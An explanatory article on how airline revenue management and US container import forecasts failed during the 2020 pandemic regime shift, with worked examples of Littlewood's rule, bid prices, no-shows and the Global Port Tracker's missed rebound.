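# Airline and Freight Forecasting Failures in 2020 and What They Teach About Deployed Models Under Regime Shift

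## How airline and freight forecasts work, and what changed in 2020

Airlines and freight carriers sell space that is worthless once the aircraft or ship has left, and they rely on forecasts to decide how much of it to offer, to whom and at what price. In early 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic changed travel and trade so fast that forecasts based on earlier years no longer matched either market. A lasting change like this in the process that generates the data is called a regime shift, and it can affect any deployed model trained on past data.

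The airline side mostly concerns revenue management (RM), the practice of forecasting demand for a fixed number of seats and deciding which fares to offer at each moment before departure. It began at BOAC, a predecessor of British Airways. In the early 1970s BOAC started selling cheap seats to people who booked at least 21 days ahead, so it had to decide how many seats to hold for passengers who would book late and pay full fare. McGill and van Ryzin, in *Revenue Management* (1999), trace the field to a 1972 paper in which BOAC's Littlewood addressed this problem, which a journal later reprinted as *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* (2005).

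American Airlines turned the idea into a large automated system in January 1985. It could then match the fares of PeopleExpress, a low-cost rival, on thousands of departures without discounting seats that would sell for more. PeopleExpress went from a $60 million profit in 1984 to a loss of over $160 million in 1986, according to van Ryzin and Talluri (2005) in *An Introduction to Revenue Management*. They write that, by most estimates, RM brings in about 4% to 5% of revenue, which is roughly a big carrier's entire profit in a good year. They describe hundreds of thousands of origin-destination pairs, each on sale at dozens of prices for hundreds of days ahead. That is too many prices to set by hand, as airline staff had to try to do in 2020.

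### From past bookings to the seats on sale

Airlines can sell the same seat at different price levels, called fare classes, so a passenger in seat 23A may have paid several times what the passenger in 23B paid. United Airlines' *UP from the Abyss* (2022), a set of slides on the company's RM, lists nine sample classes for one route. They range from class Y, which costs $600, is refundable and stays on sale up to the day of departure, to class K, which costs $50, is not refundable and must be bought 21 days ahead. The RM system opens and closes these classes for each flight, and the slides show some of them closed for Thanksgiving, November 24, 2022.

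To decide what to close, the system first needs a forecast. *COVID Task Force 7*, from the RM software company PROS, lists four inputs: current bookings, seats available for sale, a calendar of holidays and special events, and historical bookings. The forecast relies heavily on historical bookings because air travel follows strong weekly and yearly cycles. The forecaster compares a flight with the booking curves of similar past flights, which show how bookings built up as departure approached. If earlier Monday morning flights had 30 bookings forty days out and finished with 90, a flight that now has 30 bookings at the same point will probably finish near 90 too, provided that people still book the way they used to.

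An optimiser then turns the forecast into controls, such as booking limits, which cap the number of seats the airline may sell in a fare class. Van Ryzin and Talluri give an example with 30 seats and fares of $100, $75 and $50. The airline sells at most 8 seats at $50, at most 18 at the two lower fares combined, and up to 30 in all. Airlines nest the limits in this way so that the $100 class is never closed while a cheaper one is open.

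The airline can apply the same policy using a bid price instead, which is the lowest fare worth accepting for a seat. It equals what the airline expects to earn by holding the seat back. In the 30-seat example, the bid price is below $50 while more than 22 seats remain, so every fare class is open. It rises above $50 when 22 seats are left and above $75 when 12 are left, closing one class each time. The simulated system in *Outlier detection in network revenue management* (2021) follows this rule and offers only the fare classes that bring in more than the bid price.

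All this has to happen before a customer requests a seat. McGill and van Ryzin cite a peak load of five thousand transactions per second for a large reservations system, so the system looks up a precomputed limit instead of evaluating each request. Customers buy from the fares that are open, and their purchases are added to the historical data. The forecaster then updates its estimates, which are used to set new controls for the next flight.

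How long a booking stays in that history varies between systems. *Optimizing Revenue Maximization and Demand Learning in Airline Revenue Management* (2022) uses a simplified model in which the history has a fixed size, so each day's bookings replace the oldest record. An unusual month therefore stays in the data until newer records have replaced it, even after travel has returned to normal.

Airlines also forecast no-shows, the booked passengers who do not turn up. If an airline expects five no-shows on a 100-seat flight, it can sell about 105 tickets. Seats go empty if the forecast is too low, while if it is too high, the airline has to turn away ticketed passengers, who can then claim compensation. No-shows are most common on fully refundable tickets, so a change in refund rules can make the forecast wrong even if the number of bookings holds steady.

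Booking records also show only sales, while the forecaster needs demand. Once a class closes, the airline typically has no record of the people who would have bought it. If the limit was 60 and the airline sold 60, demand may have been 60 or 95. Statisticians call such data censored. RM systems try to estimate the missing demand, a step the industry calls unconstraining, and *Better unconstraining of airline demand data in revenue management systems* (2002) compares six ways of doing it. Cancelled flights also hide demand. PROS's Jander points out in *How Airlines Keep Demand Forecasts Accurate in Turbulent Times* that a flight that never operated shows zero demand because there was no service to book.

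### Littlewood's rule

The simplest version of the optimiser has two fares, and low-fare customers book first. The airline must decide how many seats to hold back for high-fare customers who have not yet booked.

Suppose that x seats remain and someone asks for one at the low fare. Selling it brings in the low fare for certain. Refusing brings in the high fare, but only if at least x high-fare customers come later, since otherwise that last seat flies empty. So the airline should accept as long as the low fare is at least the high fare multiplied by the probability of that much high-fare demand. The probability shrinks as x grows, which means that there is a single crossover point. Treating demand as continuous, the airline protects y seats, where

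P(high-fare demand > y) = low fare / high fare.

Suppose a flight has 100 seats and fares of $300 and $150. High-fare demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. The fare ratio is 0.5, and a normal variable exceeds its mean half the time, so the airline protects 40 seats for high-fare passengers and sells up to 60 at $150. The same calculation gives the bid prices. With 50 seats left, the chance that high-fare demand exceeds 50 is about 16%, so the last seat is worth about $48 and the airline should accept a $150 request. With 30 seats left, the chance that demand exceeds 30 is about 84% and the bid price is about $252, so the airline should refuse the same request.

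The protection level depends more on the demand forecast than on the fares. Cutting the low fare from $225 to $100 raises it only from about 33 seats to about 44. When the low fare is half the high fare, the standard deviation has no effect, and each seat of error in the forecast mean changes the protection level by one seat.

Suppose the system still protects 40 seats but only 10 high-fare customers come. If plenty of people wanted the cheap fare, the flight leaves with 60 low-fare and 10 high-fare passengers, and the 30 empty seats cost the airline $4,500. If low-fare demand has also collapsed, it never reaches the limit of 60, so the rule has no effect. PROS makes the same point about 2020, when the bid price could fall to zero with enough spare capacity, and an airline does not need software to set a minimum price of zero.

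Real flights have more than two fare classes. The most popular way to extend Littlewood's rule to them is a heuristic called EMSR-b (expected marginal seat revenue), which treats all the classes above a given class as one class with a weighted average fare, then applies the rule to those two classes. Exact solutions exist, but van Ryzin and Talluri found that they were rarely used in practice. Defenders of the heuristics argue that better demand forecasts are worth more than better optimisation.

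The rule also assumes that demand for the high fare does not depend on whether the low fare is open, and van Ryzin and Talluri concede that this is not really true. Some people who would pay $300 will buy a $150 ticket if one is available. Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, worked out what happens when an airline ignores this behavior. The more cheap seats it opens, the fewer expensive ones it sells. Those lower sales reduce the forecast of high-fare demand, so the system protects fewer seats, and the next flight sells even fewer expensive tickets.

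Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt give the example of a 100-seat flight on which the low fare is 70% of the high fare. The best policy was to protect 95 seats for high-fare passengers. An airline that applied its mistaken model once would have protected 70, but one that kept updating the model from its own sales drove protection down to the worst possible level. Their 2006 journal paper sets out the conditions under which this happens.

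In that example, the loop produces bad data even though outside conditions stay the same, because its own decisions determine which sales appear in its data. More data does not fix this, so an airline's system may not correct itself after a shock, however long the airline waits.

### What freight forecasts are for

Freight has no single loop of this kind. Importers, ports, trucking companies and carriers each forecast the part of the chain they pay for.

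Ports and importers track container volumes in twenty-foot equivalent units (TEU), with a standard 40-foot container counting as two. Terminals use volume forecasts to plan labour and yard space, and retailers use them to judge whether goods ordered from Asia will get through the port in time. The best-known American forecast is the Global Port Tracker, which the consultancy Hackett Associates produces for the National Retail Federation (NRF), a trade group. According to the NRF's *Global Port Tracker* (2024), it follows import volumes, vessel services, congestion and gate operations at ports on the West, East and Gulf coasts, including Los Angeles, Long Beach and Houston. The Tracker still comes out every month, and S&P Global's *US imports to hit record high in July amid pre-tariff push* (2026) drew on it to report an early import peak that surprised many market observers.

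Trucking forecasts predict rates. A company with regular loads usually agrees on a contract rate with trucking companies in advance, often for a year, and buys the rest of its transport on the spot market, one load at a time at the day's price. The contract normally fixes a price but doesn't guarantee a truck. The trucking company can refuse a load offered at the contract rate, which is called a tender rejection, and it has good reason to when spot rates are higher. The shipper then has to find another truck, often on the spot market. Rate forecasts therefore help shippers decide how much freight to commit to contracts and how much money to set aside for loads that trucking companies reject.

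Space on ships and aircraft is hard to add at short notice. Shipping lines can cancel sailings when they expect little cargo, which leaves importers short of space if more cargo arrives than expected. Much air cargo flies in the holds of passenger aircraft, so cargo planners depend on schedules that other people set for passengers.

These forecasts differ in how automated they are. Airline RM is an automated model whose output directly determines what customers can buy, with analysts watching for exceptions. The consultancy BCG offers a container forecasting tool that fits regressions to past trade and to economic series such as GDP, industrial production and unemployment, then lets the user vary the outlook from optimistic to conservative. The Global Port Tracker is published by a consultancy as an expert forecast, and importers decide how to respond to it. A wrong RM forecast can close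 a fare class overnight without anyone having read it, while an error in an expert outlook does harm only after someone relies on it.

### Outliers, drift and regime shifts

Forecasters had ways of handling unusual data long before 2020, but most were meant for outliers. An outlier is an observation, such as one flight's bookings, that a different process produced while the rest stayed normal. A trade fair or a sports championship can cause one. Rennie, Cleophas and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management*, describe two kinds of damage. The airline sets the wrong booking limits for the flight itself, and the unusual bookings then distort the data used for later forecasts. At the airlines and railways they looked at, analysts examined booking patterns by eye and used their intuition to correct the data, the forecast or the booking limits.

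Under gradual drift, business travellers may book a little later each year, or a new competitor may take a few passengers each month. A forecasting model that gives recent flights more weight than old ones will usually keep up with these changes.

A regime shift also changes the process, but abruptly or by a large amount, and the change lasts. On its first day, it looks just like an outlier. Bacon, in *Why statistics + storytelling = reliable revenue management*, gives a hypothetical case in which bookings were 25% above forecast yesterday, 8.9% above over the past week, and level with forecast over the past two weeks. The algorithm raises its forecast by 3.1%. That caution is right if yesterday was an outlier, but if it was the start of a lasting change, the forecast will lag far behind for days or weeks. The booking numbers alone can't show which it was.

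Data-cleaning rules can make the problem worse. One proposal that Rennie and colleagues cite would drop observations more than three standard deviations from the mean. This is a sensible way to remove unusual demand caused by a trade fair, but after a regime shift it discards the only data that describe the new market.

Machine learning researchers use a related term, out of distribution, for inputs or conditions unlike those a model was trained on. A regime shift often produces such inputs, as when an airline has almost no bookings for the next month. But inputs can also look ordinary while their meaning changes. Thirty bookings forty days before departure was an unremarkable number in 2019. If most of the thirty passengers now hold refundable tickets and are waiting to see whether a border opens, the airline can no longer expect the flight to finish with ninety bookings. A check that looks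 only for unusual inputs will miss this change.

### The year in figures

The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on March 11, 2020. United Airlines' slides describe a first phase of slashed schedules and "wild no-shows", then a period of excess capacity. Restrictions differed between countries and kept changing, and each wave of infections during the recovery was unlike the last. This made forecasting harder than one abrupt change would have, because the weeks after one wave were a poor guide to the weeks after the next.

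Container imports at the ports in the Global Port Tracker also fell, to 9.5 million TEU in the first half of 2020, down 10.1% from a year earlier, Chain Store Age reported. The National Retail Federation counted 1.61 million TEU in June.

Freight then recovered. Volume reached a monthly record of 2.1 million TEU in August, rose slightly in September, and set another record of 2.21 million in October, up 17.6% from a year earlier, according to the National Retail Federation's *Retail imports still strong after setting new records for the holiday season*. Holt (2020) reported for S&P Global that consumer demand for foreign goods did not weaken towards the end of the year as expected. December volume was 2.11 million TEU, 22.3% above December 2019.

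The ports handled a record 22 million TEU in 2020, 1.9% more than in 2019, according to Shop-Eat-Surf's *Retail Imports Expected to Hit Repeated Monthly Records* (2021). That small annual increase hid a large rise within the year. Subtracting the first half leaves about 12.5 million TEU for the second, nearly a third more than the ports handled from January to June. At the Port of Los Angeles, volume rose 42% from the first half to the second (Holt, 2021), even though the port's total for the year fell 1.5%.

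Air travel had no such rebound. *Airline response to COVID-19* (2021), an article by Laurie Garrow, Lavanya Marla and John-Paul Clarke for INFORMS, the operations research society, reports that as of January 5, 2021, US air passengers were down 52% and departures down 37% from pre-pandemic levels. Domestic load factors, the share of seats filled, averaged 61%, down from 85% the year before. Passenger numbers had fallen more than departures, so the average flight carried about a quarter fewer people. Airlines had left some seats empty deliberately, as most US carriers at first blocked middle seats.

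The passengers who still flew also behaved differently. They booked only about ten days ahead, and more of their trips were for leisure than for business. Nearly all tickets had also become refundable. An airline that halved its old forecasts could therefore still have been wrong about when people would book, what they would pay and whether they would turn up.

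## What broke inside airline revenue management systems

In 2020 almost all the inputs to airline RM systems changed within weeks. Airline staff described the damage at industry conferences, and RM software companies wrote about it. They agreed that the old forecasts had failed but disagreed about how much of the old data was still useful.

### The booking history

Sander Stomph, a vice president at KLM, told airline analysts in October 2020 that the old booking curves were no longer relevant and the training data for machine learning algorithms were no longer valid, INFORMS reported. When Alaska Airlines installed a new RM system that year, it loaded only part of its old data. Kevin Ger, its head of revenue management, told the travel news site Skift that the old data "didn't really represent the post-Covid reality".

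*Rethinking airline revenue management forecasting*, by Amadeus, the company that supplied Alaska's system, explains how the software stores this history. One part of the database holds a year of departed flights, and the other holds a year of live sales for upcoming flights. The forecaster normally estimates everything from the departed flights, then uses live sales to adjust the volume for particular dates. By summer 2020, the departed flights came from either before the pandemic or during the collapse, and neither period was a good guide to autumn demand.

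Some parts of the forecast held up better than others. Amadeus expected seasonal and day-of-week patterns to survive, but total volume, booking curves and willingness to pay to be volatile. *Airline OR Innovations Soar During COVID-19 Recovery* (Garrow, Lurkin and Marla, 2022), a review of four industry conferences from 2021, describes work by Fiig and Wittman that found the same division. For example, Americans still wanted to fly at Thanksgiving. A forecast could therefore be far too high overall and still be right about which days would be busiest.

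PROS argued that recent history still helped to predict the near future, because bookings in one week are correlated with bookings in the next. It said the pandemic had shortened both the history worth using and the period anyone could forecast, which it called a "temporal squeeze". It conceded that a shorter history means less data and less confidence, and suggested adding other data, as retailers do with website visits and search terms.

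PROS sells forecasting software, so it had a commercial reason to defend the use of historical data. But independent support comes from *Modeling price-sensitive demand in turbulent times* (2024), in which Meyer, Kauermann and colleagues adapted a pricing model to the pandemic at a European network airline. The model had learned from flights whose booking period had ended. They switched to a dataset that also included recent sales for future flights, and accepted that this might bias the model's seasonal estimates. A few months of sales can correct the level of a forecast, but Amadeus points out that seasonal patterns need at least a full year of data, so the seasonal part still had to come from the older data that KLM and Alaska distrusted.

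That history also had gaps where airlines had cancelled flights. Garrow reports in *The First 100 Days* that airlines cut capacity by 80% to 95% in March and April 2020. Copa Airlines of Panama, which flew 104 aircraft before the pandemic, still had all of them grounded in June. Suppose a Monday flight carried 90 passengers a week for two weeks and was cancelled in the third. If the database records the cancellation as zero demand, the average drops to 60. Leaving that week out keeps the average at 90, which may be just as wrong if travellers have stopped booking.

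*Using forecasting to evaluate the impact of COVID‐19 on passenger air transport* compared actual traffic with a forecast of traffic without the pandemic, then estimated how much each route restriction had contributed to the decline. It attributed 57% of the decline to weaker demand and 43% to restricted supply. The split is approximate because it assumes that passengers would otherwise have kept to their old routes. Still, a system that treated every missing passenger as missing demand would have greatly overstated the fall in demand.

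Connecting journeys had too little data even in normal times. *Zero displacement cost model* (Qiu, 2020) gives an example of an itinerary whose daily bookings over a week were 0, 1, 0, 0, 2, 1 and 0. The standard deviation, 0.73, is larger than the mean the airline is trying to forecast, 0.57. Qiu writes that this "small numbers" problem became a "zero numbers" problem during the outbreak, when many of these series fell to zero.

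### Booking curves, cancellations and no-shows

Fewer people booked, and they booked closer to departure. The booking horizon had shrunk to about ten days by late 2020, and the aviation data company Cirium reported that 40% of bookings that summer were last-minute, some made only one to three days before travel.

The flight described earlier usually has 30 bookings forty days out and finishes with 90. If all 90 passengers now book in the last ten days, it has no bookings at forty days. A method that multiplies current bookings by three will predict zero passengers, while one that adds the usual 60 later bookings will predict 60. Both forecasts are too low, even though demand has not changed. If nobody intends to fly, the flight also has no bookings at forty days, and the second method still predicts 60. At that point, the airline cannot tell from the bookings whether passengers will book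 later or not at all.

Meyer and colleagues studied sales up to April 2021 on routes from six European countries. Before the pandemic, bookings rose steadily as departure approached. From 2020 the booking curve was flat, with bookings arriving sporadically throughout the 100 days before departure. The researchers suggest that cheap tickets with free cancellation may have contributed, since people could book early without much risk. However, managers at Finnair and Lufthansa said in 2021 that passengers were booking much closer to departure. The two accounts may describe different routes or months. Under either account the old curve was wrong, but moving the whole curve towards the departure date could also have produced wrong forecasts.

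Booking time had also helped airlines guess who was travelling, because business travellers tend to book late. Ger told Skift that one of Alaska Airlines' core challenges was protecting enough seats for these passengers when nobody knew when they would return. By 2021 the leisure passengers had changed too. Garrow and colleagues report that Alex Matson of Alaska described people with unused travel credits and a lot of saved holiday time, many of whom cared less about price than leisure travellers usually do.

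A booking also became weaker evidence that someone would fly. Many airlines waived their change and cancellation fees, and the Turkish low-cost carrier Pegasus let passengers change tickets for free as often as they liked. Air Canada stopped relying on historical data for its no-show forecasts and made them manually for a time.

The cost of a bad no-show forecast depended on how full the flight was. If an airline had sold 105 tickets for 100 seats and 20 people stayed away, it flew with 85 passengers and 15 empty seats that it might have sold. If it had sold only 60 tickets, 20 no-shows would not have lost it any sales, because 40 seats were already free.

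No-shows still mattered in deciding which flights to cancel. American Airlines built a new cancellation model early in the pandemic, and Garrow writes that it had to allow for abnormally high no-show rates, among other things. The model moved passengers from cancelled flights onto others without exceeding social-distancing limits. Counting every booking as a passenger would have overstated how full those other flights would be.

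### Schedules that kept changing

Before the pandemic, the number of seats for sale was usually a reliable input because schedules were fairly stable. In 2020 many airlines advertised far more flights than they would operate. Eric Ruhlin, who ran revenue decision support at United, said the challenge was to work out the real demand, keep flights on sale until the airline knew how much it could fly, and then cut the schedule. Stomph said KLM was moving towards building 100 schedules instead of one and choosing among them as late as possible.

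This could make a bid price wrong even when the demand forecast was right. Suppose two 100-seat flights leave on the same morning, each with 45 passengers who paid $150, and the airline correctly expects 8 more on each at $300. With 55 seats left on each flight, the airline has no reason to hold any back from low-fare customers. Then it cancels one flight and moves everyone to the other, which now has 90 passengers and 10 seats left for 16 high-fare customers. The airline earns $16,500. If it had known from the start that only one flight would operate, it could have sold 84 low-fare seats and 16 high-fare seats for $17,400.

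New schedules also made it harder to match flights with historical data. Vinod (2021), who was chief scientist at the travel software company Sabre until 2020, argues in *An approach to adaptive robust revenue management with continuous demand management* that this data lost further value because airlines were designing schedules from scratch, with new times, routes and frequencies. For example, past bookings on a 9 a.m. flight that was one of six a day are a poor guide to demand when it is the only flight of the day.

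### Bid prices near zero

Spare capacity pushes bid prices down, because holding back a seat that will probably fly empty is worth little. On the 100-seat flight with fares of $300 and $150, the pre-pandemic forecast of high-fare demand had a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. If 80 seats are still unsold, the last one will sell at the high fare only if about 80 high-fare customers appear. The chance of that is about 3 in 100,000, so even the old forecast gives a bid price of about one cent.

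At that price every fare class is open, and the system doesn't help the airline decide what to charge. PROS explains that a conventional RM system sets only a lower limit on the fare, which is useful when seats are scarce. It does not estimate the most a customer would pay. Suppose 8 people would pay $300 and 12 would pay $150. The airline earns $4,200 if it can charge each group what it would pay, but only $3,000 if all 20 buy the $150 ticket. Refundability had been one reason to buy the more expensive ticket, but in 2020 cheap tickets were refundable too. Peter Belobaba of MIT argued that estimating price sensitivity had therefore become much more important, even with so few passengers.

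An airline could also lose money by keeping its bid prices too high. In an example from Qiu, a passenger travelling from A to C through B pays $500, while two local passengers would pay $380 for the first flight and $420 for the second. If both flights will fill, accepting the connecting passenger costs the airline $800 in local fares, so it should refuse. If both will leave with empty seats, the connecting passenger displaces nobody and the whole $500 is extra revenue. A system that still forecast full flights would reject the passenger and lose the $500.

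Most of the concern at the time was about prices that were too low. Guerrini, McCaleb and colleagues, writing for BCG early in the crisis, warned that RM algorithms tend to cut fares when demand falls, to attract customers. They thought this would not work when there was no demand to stimulate. They also thought the systems' price elasticities, which measure how strongly demand responds to price, came from a travel market that no longer existed.

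Suppose a 10% fare cut normally brings in 15% more passengers. A flight with 60 passengers at $150 would then have 69 at $135, and revenue would rise from $9,000 to $9,315. With only 12 passengers, the same percentage response adds about two passengers and $63 in revenue. If nobody responds because borders are closed or people fear infection, revenue falls from $1,800 to $1,620.

The BCG consultants gave no data to show that elasticities had changed, and Meyer and colleagues found no significant change in their estimates through two waves of infection. That is evidence against the consultants' claim, but it isn't conclusive, because a moderate change would have been hard to detect with so few bookings. The warning about fare cuts doesn't depend on that claim. As the example shows, even if the percentage response to a fare cut is stable, the cut adds few bookings when hardly anyone is booking.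 Meyer and colleagues concluded that travel would probably recover through safer conditions, not cheaper tickets.

Average US fares did not collapse. In the second quarter of 2020, United's average domestic one-way fare fell 10% from a year earlier to $228, Delta's fell 14% to $208 and Frontier's fell 8% to $68, according to government data in Skift's *Airlines Tweak Their Pricing Strategies to Adopt New Ways to Boost Revenue*, while demand was down more than 70% on many routes. These figures rule out widespread deep fare cuts at those airlines, but they don't show what the RM systems recommended. United's staff "turned off" forecasts early in the pandemic, so people may have prevented some cuts.

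### The same error in collapse and rebound

The 100-seat flight also shows why the size of a forecast error is a poor measure of its cost. The airline protects one seat for each high-fare customer it expects, so it protects 40 seats under the 2019 forecast.

When demand collapses, 8 high-fare and 12 low-fare customers try to book. The forecast of high-fare demand is five times too high, but everyone who wants a seat gets one, so the airline earns $4,200, the same as it would have earned with a perfect forecast.

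Now suppose the system learns from those months and forecasts 8 high-fare customers. When travel recovers, the system protects 8 seats and sells the other 92 at $150. Then 40 high-fare customers arrive, and the airline turns 32 away. It earns $16,200 instead of the $21,000 it would have earned by protecting 40 seats.

| | Collapse | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of high-fare customers | 40 | 8 |
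| Actual high-fare customers | 8 | 40 |
| Forecast error | 32 too high | 32 too low |
| Low-fare seats sold | 12 | 92 |
| Revenue | $4,200 | $16,200 |
| Revenue with a correct forecast | $4,200 | $21,000 |
| Cost of the error | $0 | $4,800 |

The forecast is wrong by 32 passengers both times. The error costs money in the rebound because seats are scarce and each high-fare customer turned away has lost a seat to someone paying $150 less. If only 60 low-fare customers had wanted to fly, 40 seats would have remained and the airline would have lost nothing. US load factors averaged 61% at the time, so many flights were probably closer to the collapse case. But blocking middle seats made seats scarce again sooner, because an aircraft with a third of its seats blocked is full at 67% of its normal capacity.

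A system could adjust to the drop in demand fairly quickly. PROS says in *COVID Task Force 2* that its forecaster generally adapts in 8 to 16 weeks without intervention, and that the low bookings would also lower its seasonal forecast for the following year.

The costly error is also harder to see. For the collapse flight, the records show a forecast of 40 high-fare sales and a result of 8, which any accuracy report would flag. For the rebound flight, they show a forecast of 8 and a result of 8. The 32 customers the airline turned away left no sales record, so the forecast looks perfect unless the airline estimates this unrecorded demand. If it doesn't, the next forecast is 8 again. Kleywegt and colleagues described a similar problem, in which an airline's own controls produce the sales figures that seem to justify them.

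Accuracy measures that ignore whether a forecast was too high or too low, such as the average absolute error, give both flights a score of 32. In PROS's *Deep Dive into Forecast Accuracy to Drive Better Revenue Management Decisions*, a speaker recommends looking at bias, the average error with its sign kept, and says it seems to be the best predictor of revenue. Bias differs between the two flights, but it averages to zero across them even though the airline has lost $4,800. An airline would have to calculate bias separately for full and empty flights to find the problem.

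### How strong the evidence is

Much of what airlines said about these failures comes from conferences of AGIFORS, an association of airline operations researchers. *How COVID-19 is impacting and reshaping the airline industry* (Garrow and Lurkin, 2021) reports that the October 2020 meeting had speakers from KLM and Airbus and panels with representatives of 11 airlines. It is hard to doubt that booking curves and no-show forecasts failed, because these people worked with the systems and airlines with different software and networks reported similar problems. But the speakers seldom said how large the errors were, and an airline has little reason to reveal that to competitors.

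The vendors also had a commercial interest in how airlines understood the failure. Travel Weekly's *Pandemic prompts airline revenue management shake-up* describes start-ups using the crisis to win customers from the established companies. One of them, Flyr, had signed five of its seven airline clients in the previous six months. Start-ups benefited if airlines believed the old systems were obsolete, while PROS and Amadeus benefited if new settings or an added feature seemed like enough. Even Ger's comments about Alaska's old data came with the announcement of a new system.

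The few published error figures mostly describe normal times. Garrow and colleagues report that a Sabre machine learning model had an average error of 18.2% on data from before the pandemic, against 35.9% for a simple seasonal forecast. A model at Air Canada improved accuracy by more than 25% on average across 60 routes, also on pre-pandemic data. Both results measure the gain from a better forecasting method, not how much worse an existing system became in 2020.

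The closest figures for the effect of forecast errors on revenue come from simulation. *Can demand forecast accuracy be linked to airline revenue?* found that a 10% error in price elasticity reduced revenue by up to about 1%, and a 20% error by up to 4%. Amadeus cites the same article for the claim that a 10% increase in forecast accuracy can raise revenue by 1%. However, the simulated losses come from errors in a single parameter, while in 2020 forecasts of volume, timing and cancellations were all wrong at once. Vinod cites a prediction of more than $250 billion in total industry losses, but most of that money would have been lost even with perfect forecasts.

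To measure what the bad forecasts cost, an airline would need to know what it would have earned with good ones. Laage, Frejinger and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact*, show how to estimate this in ordinary conditions. Using Air Canada data, they used revenue on routes where the RM system had not changed to predict revenue on routes where it had. The error was about 1%, small enough to detect an effect of about 2%. The method depends on a stable relationship between the two groups of routes. In 2020 borders opened and closed at different times and the pandemic affected every route, so an airline had no undisturbed group to compare with.

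## How container import forecasts missed the rebound

Airlines rarely publish their forecasts, so outsiders cannot measure how wrong those forecasts were in 2020. Container import forecasts are easier to check because the Global Port Tracker publishes them several months ahead and the ports later report how much arrived. In August 2020 the Tracker forecast 1.69 million TEU for October, but the ports handled 2.21 million.

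The Tracker is a consultancy's forecast, not an autonomous model. The NRF's releases give no formula, but they quote the firm's founder, Ben Hackett, on infections, unemployment and consumer confidence, so judgement probably plays a large part in the forecast. The forecasters received new port data every month and knew about the pandemic, yet they underestimated imports for every month from July to December.

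### Forecasts and results

Before anyone knew the extent of the pandemic, Hackett Associates forecast that the ports would handle 10.47 million TEU in the first half of 2020, according to Textile World's *NRF* (2020), a trade magazine's reprint of the June release. They handled 9.5 million, so the forecast was 10% too high. In August the firm forecast about 10.1 million for the second half, and about 12.5 million arrived. That forecast was 19% too low, even though the firm made it several months into the pandemic.

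The table gives the Tracker's figures from June 2020 onwards, in millions of TEU. From August, the first figure in each row is an estimate for a month that had just ended.

| Report | July | Aug | Sept | Oct | Nov | Dec | 2020 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.66 | 1.73 | | | |
| July | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.64 | 1.70 | 1.68 | | |
| August | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.59 | 1.56 | 19.6 |
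| September | | 2.06 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.58 | 1.53 | 20.1 |
| October | | | 2.08 | 1.86 | 1.61 | 1.53 | 20.5 |
| November | | | | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.58 | 20.9 |
| December | | | | | 2.07 | 1.91 | 21.8 |
| January 2021 | | | | | | 2.02 | 21.9 |
| **Actual volume** | 1.92 | 2.10 | 2.11 | 2.21 | 2.11 | 2.11 | 22.0 |
| **August shortfall, % of actual** | 8% | 14% | 20% | 24% | 25% | 26% | 11% |

The August release, which Textile World (2020) reprinted, predicted the lowest annual total since 2016, but the year set a record high. In the last three months of the year, the ports handled a third more containers than the release had predicted.

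December had the largest error, and its forecast barely improved as the month approached. Hackett Associates forecast 1.56 million TEU in August and 1.58 million in November, which was still 25% too low. Forecasts usually get worse further ahead, but if that explained December's error, three more months of data should have reduced it more.

The annual total makes Hackett Associates look quicker to adapt than it was. Its forecast for the year rose by 1.3 million, from 19.6 million in August to 20.9 million in November. About 1.2 million of that increase came from July to October, months that had ended by the November report. The forecasts for November and December together rose by only 0.13 million. Hackett Associates first made a large change to the December forecast in its December report, when it also raised the annual total to 21.8 million.

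Repeating the 2019 figures would have been more accurate than the forecasts for late 2020, though still 15% too low for October, 20% for November and 18% for December. It would not have worked for the whole year, because it was 11% too high for the first half. By November, the forecasters knew that September imports had been 12.5% higher than a year earlier. Applying the same growth to December gives about 1.94 million, which is 8% too low, but they forecast an 8.2% fall. Extrapolating recent growth would have failed badly if imports had turned down, but the comparison shows how sharp a reversal they were predicting.

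Published accounts of that November forecast disagree. The Pacific Merchant Shipping Association (PMSA)'s *West Coast Trade Report* (2021) gives it as 1.7 million TEU for December, down 8.2%, but 1.7 million would have been a fall of only about 1%. The original release, in Textile World's *Imports Set New “Peak Season” Record As Retailers Prepare For Holidays* (2020), forecasts 1.7 million for November and 1.58 million for December, and gives the 8.2% fall for December. The Maritime Executive's *NRF Says Import Volumes Peaked and Forecasts Declines into 2021* has the same figures. PMSA evidently paired November's volume with December's percentage.

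The final figure for December was 2.11 million, according to Textile World's *NRF* (2021). The often-quoted 2.02 million was an estimate made in January, and using it would lower the August forecast's calculated error for December from 26% to 23%.

### Why the forecasters expected a fall

Imports had been erratic before the rebound. Hackett Associates estimated 1.58 million TEU for May and 1.69 million for June, and both estimates turned out too high. In the July release, reprinted by Textile World (2020), Hackett compared imports to a yo-yo, up one month and down the next for no apparent reason. Because of these swings, a single good month was little evidence of a recovery.

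There were also economic reasons to expect less demand. A supplementary unemployment benefit of $600 a week had just expired. *COVID-19 to Weigh on US Seaport Peak Shipping Season* (Baertlein, 2020) reported that the benefit had put $18 billion a week into the US economy. Jonathan Gold, the NRF's vice president for supply chain policy, said in August that retailers were being careful not to import more than they could sell.

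When imports rose anyway, the forecasters could still explain the rise as early holiday shipping. In the October release, carried by Textile World as *The National Retail Federation* (2020), Gold said that some goods that normally arrive around Halloween were already in the country. Suppose retailers normally import 100 containers a month and want 600 between July and December. If they import 120 a month from July to September to avoid delays, they need only 80 a month for the rest of the year. But if they import the extra containers because customers are buying more, they will probably need 120 a month for the rest of the year too.

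The summer figures fitted both explanations, but the two explanations led to opposite forecasts. Hackett Associates mostly followed the first, that holiday goods had come early. In the September release, Shop-Eat-Surf's *Imports Spike as Economy Continues Recovery*, the firm raised its figures for August and September but slightly cut those for November and December. By November this explanation was harder to defend. October should have been weak if it were right, but the firm now estimated that month at 2 million TEU, up from the 1.86 million it had forecast a month before.

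Other companies estimated October's growth more accurately. PMSA's *West Coast Trade Report* (2020) published their estimates that November. Panjiva, a trade data company, estimated that US container imports had grown 16.3% from a year earlier, and PIERS, another data service, estimated 20.2%. The Tracker's estimate was 6.5%, and its final figure was 17.6%. The three did not all cover the same ports, so the comparison is only approximate, but the gap suggests that better use of data already available could have corrected part of the October error.

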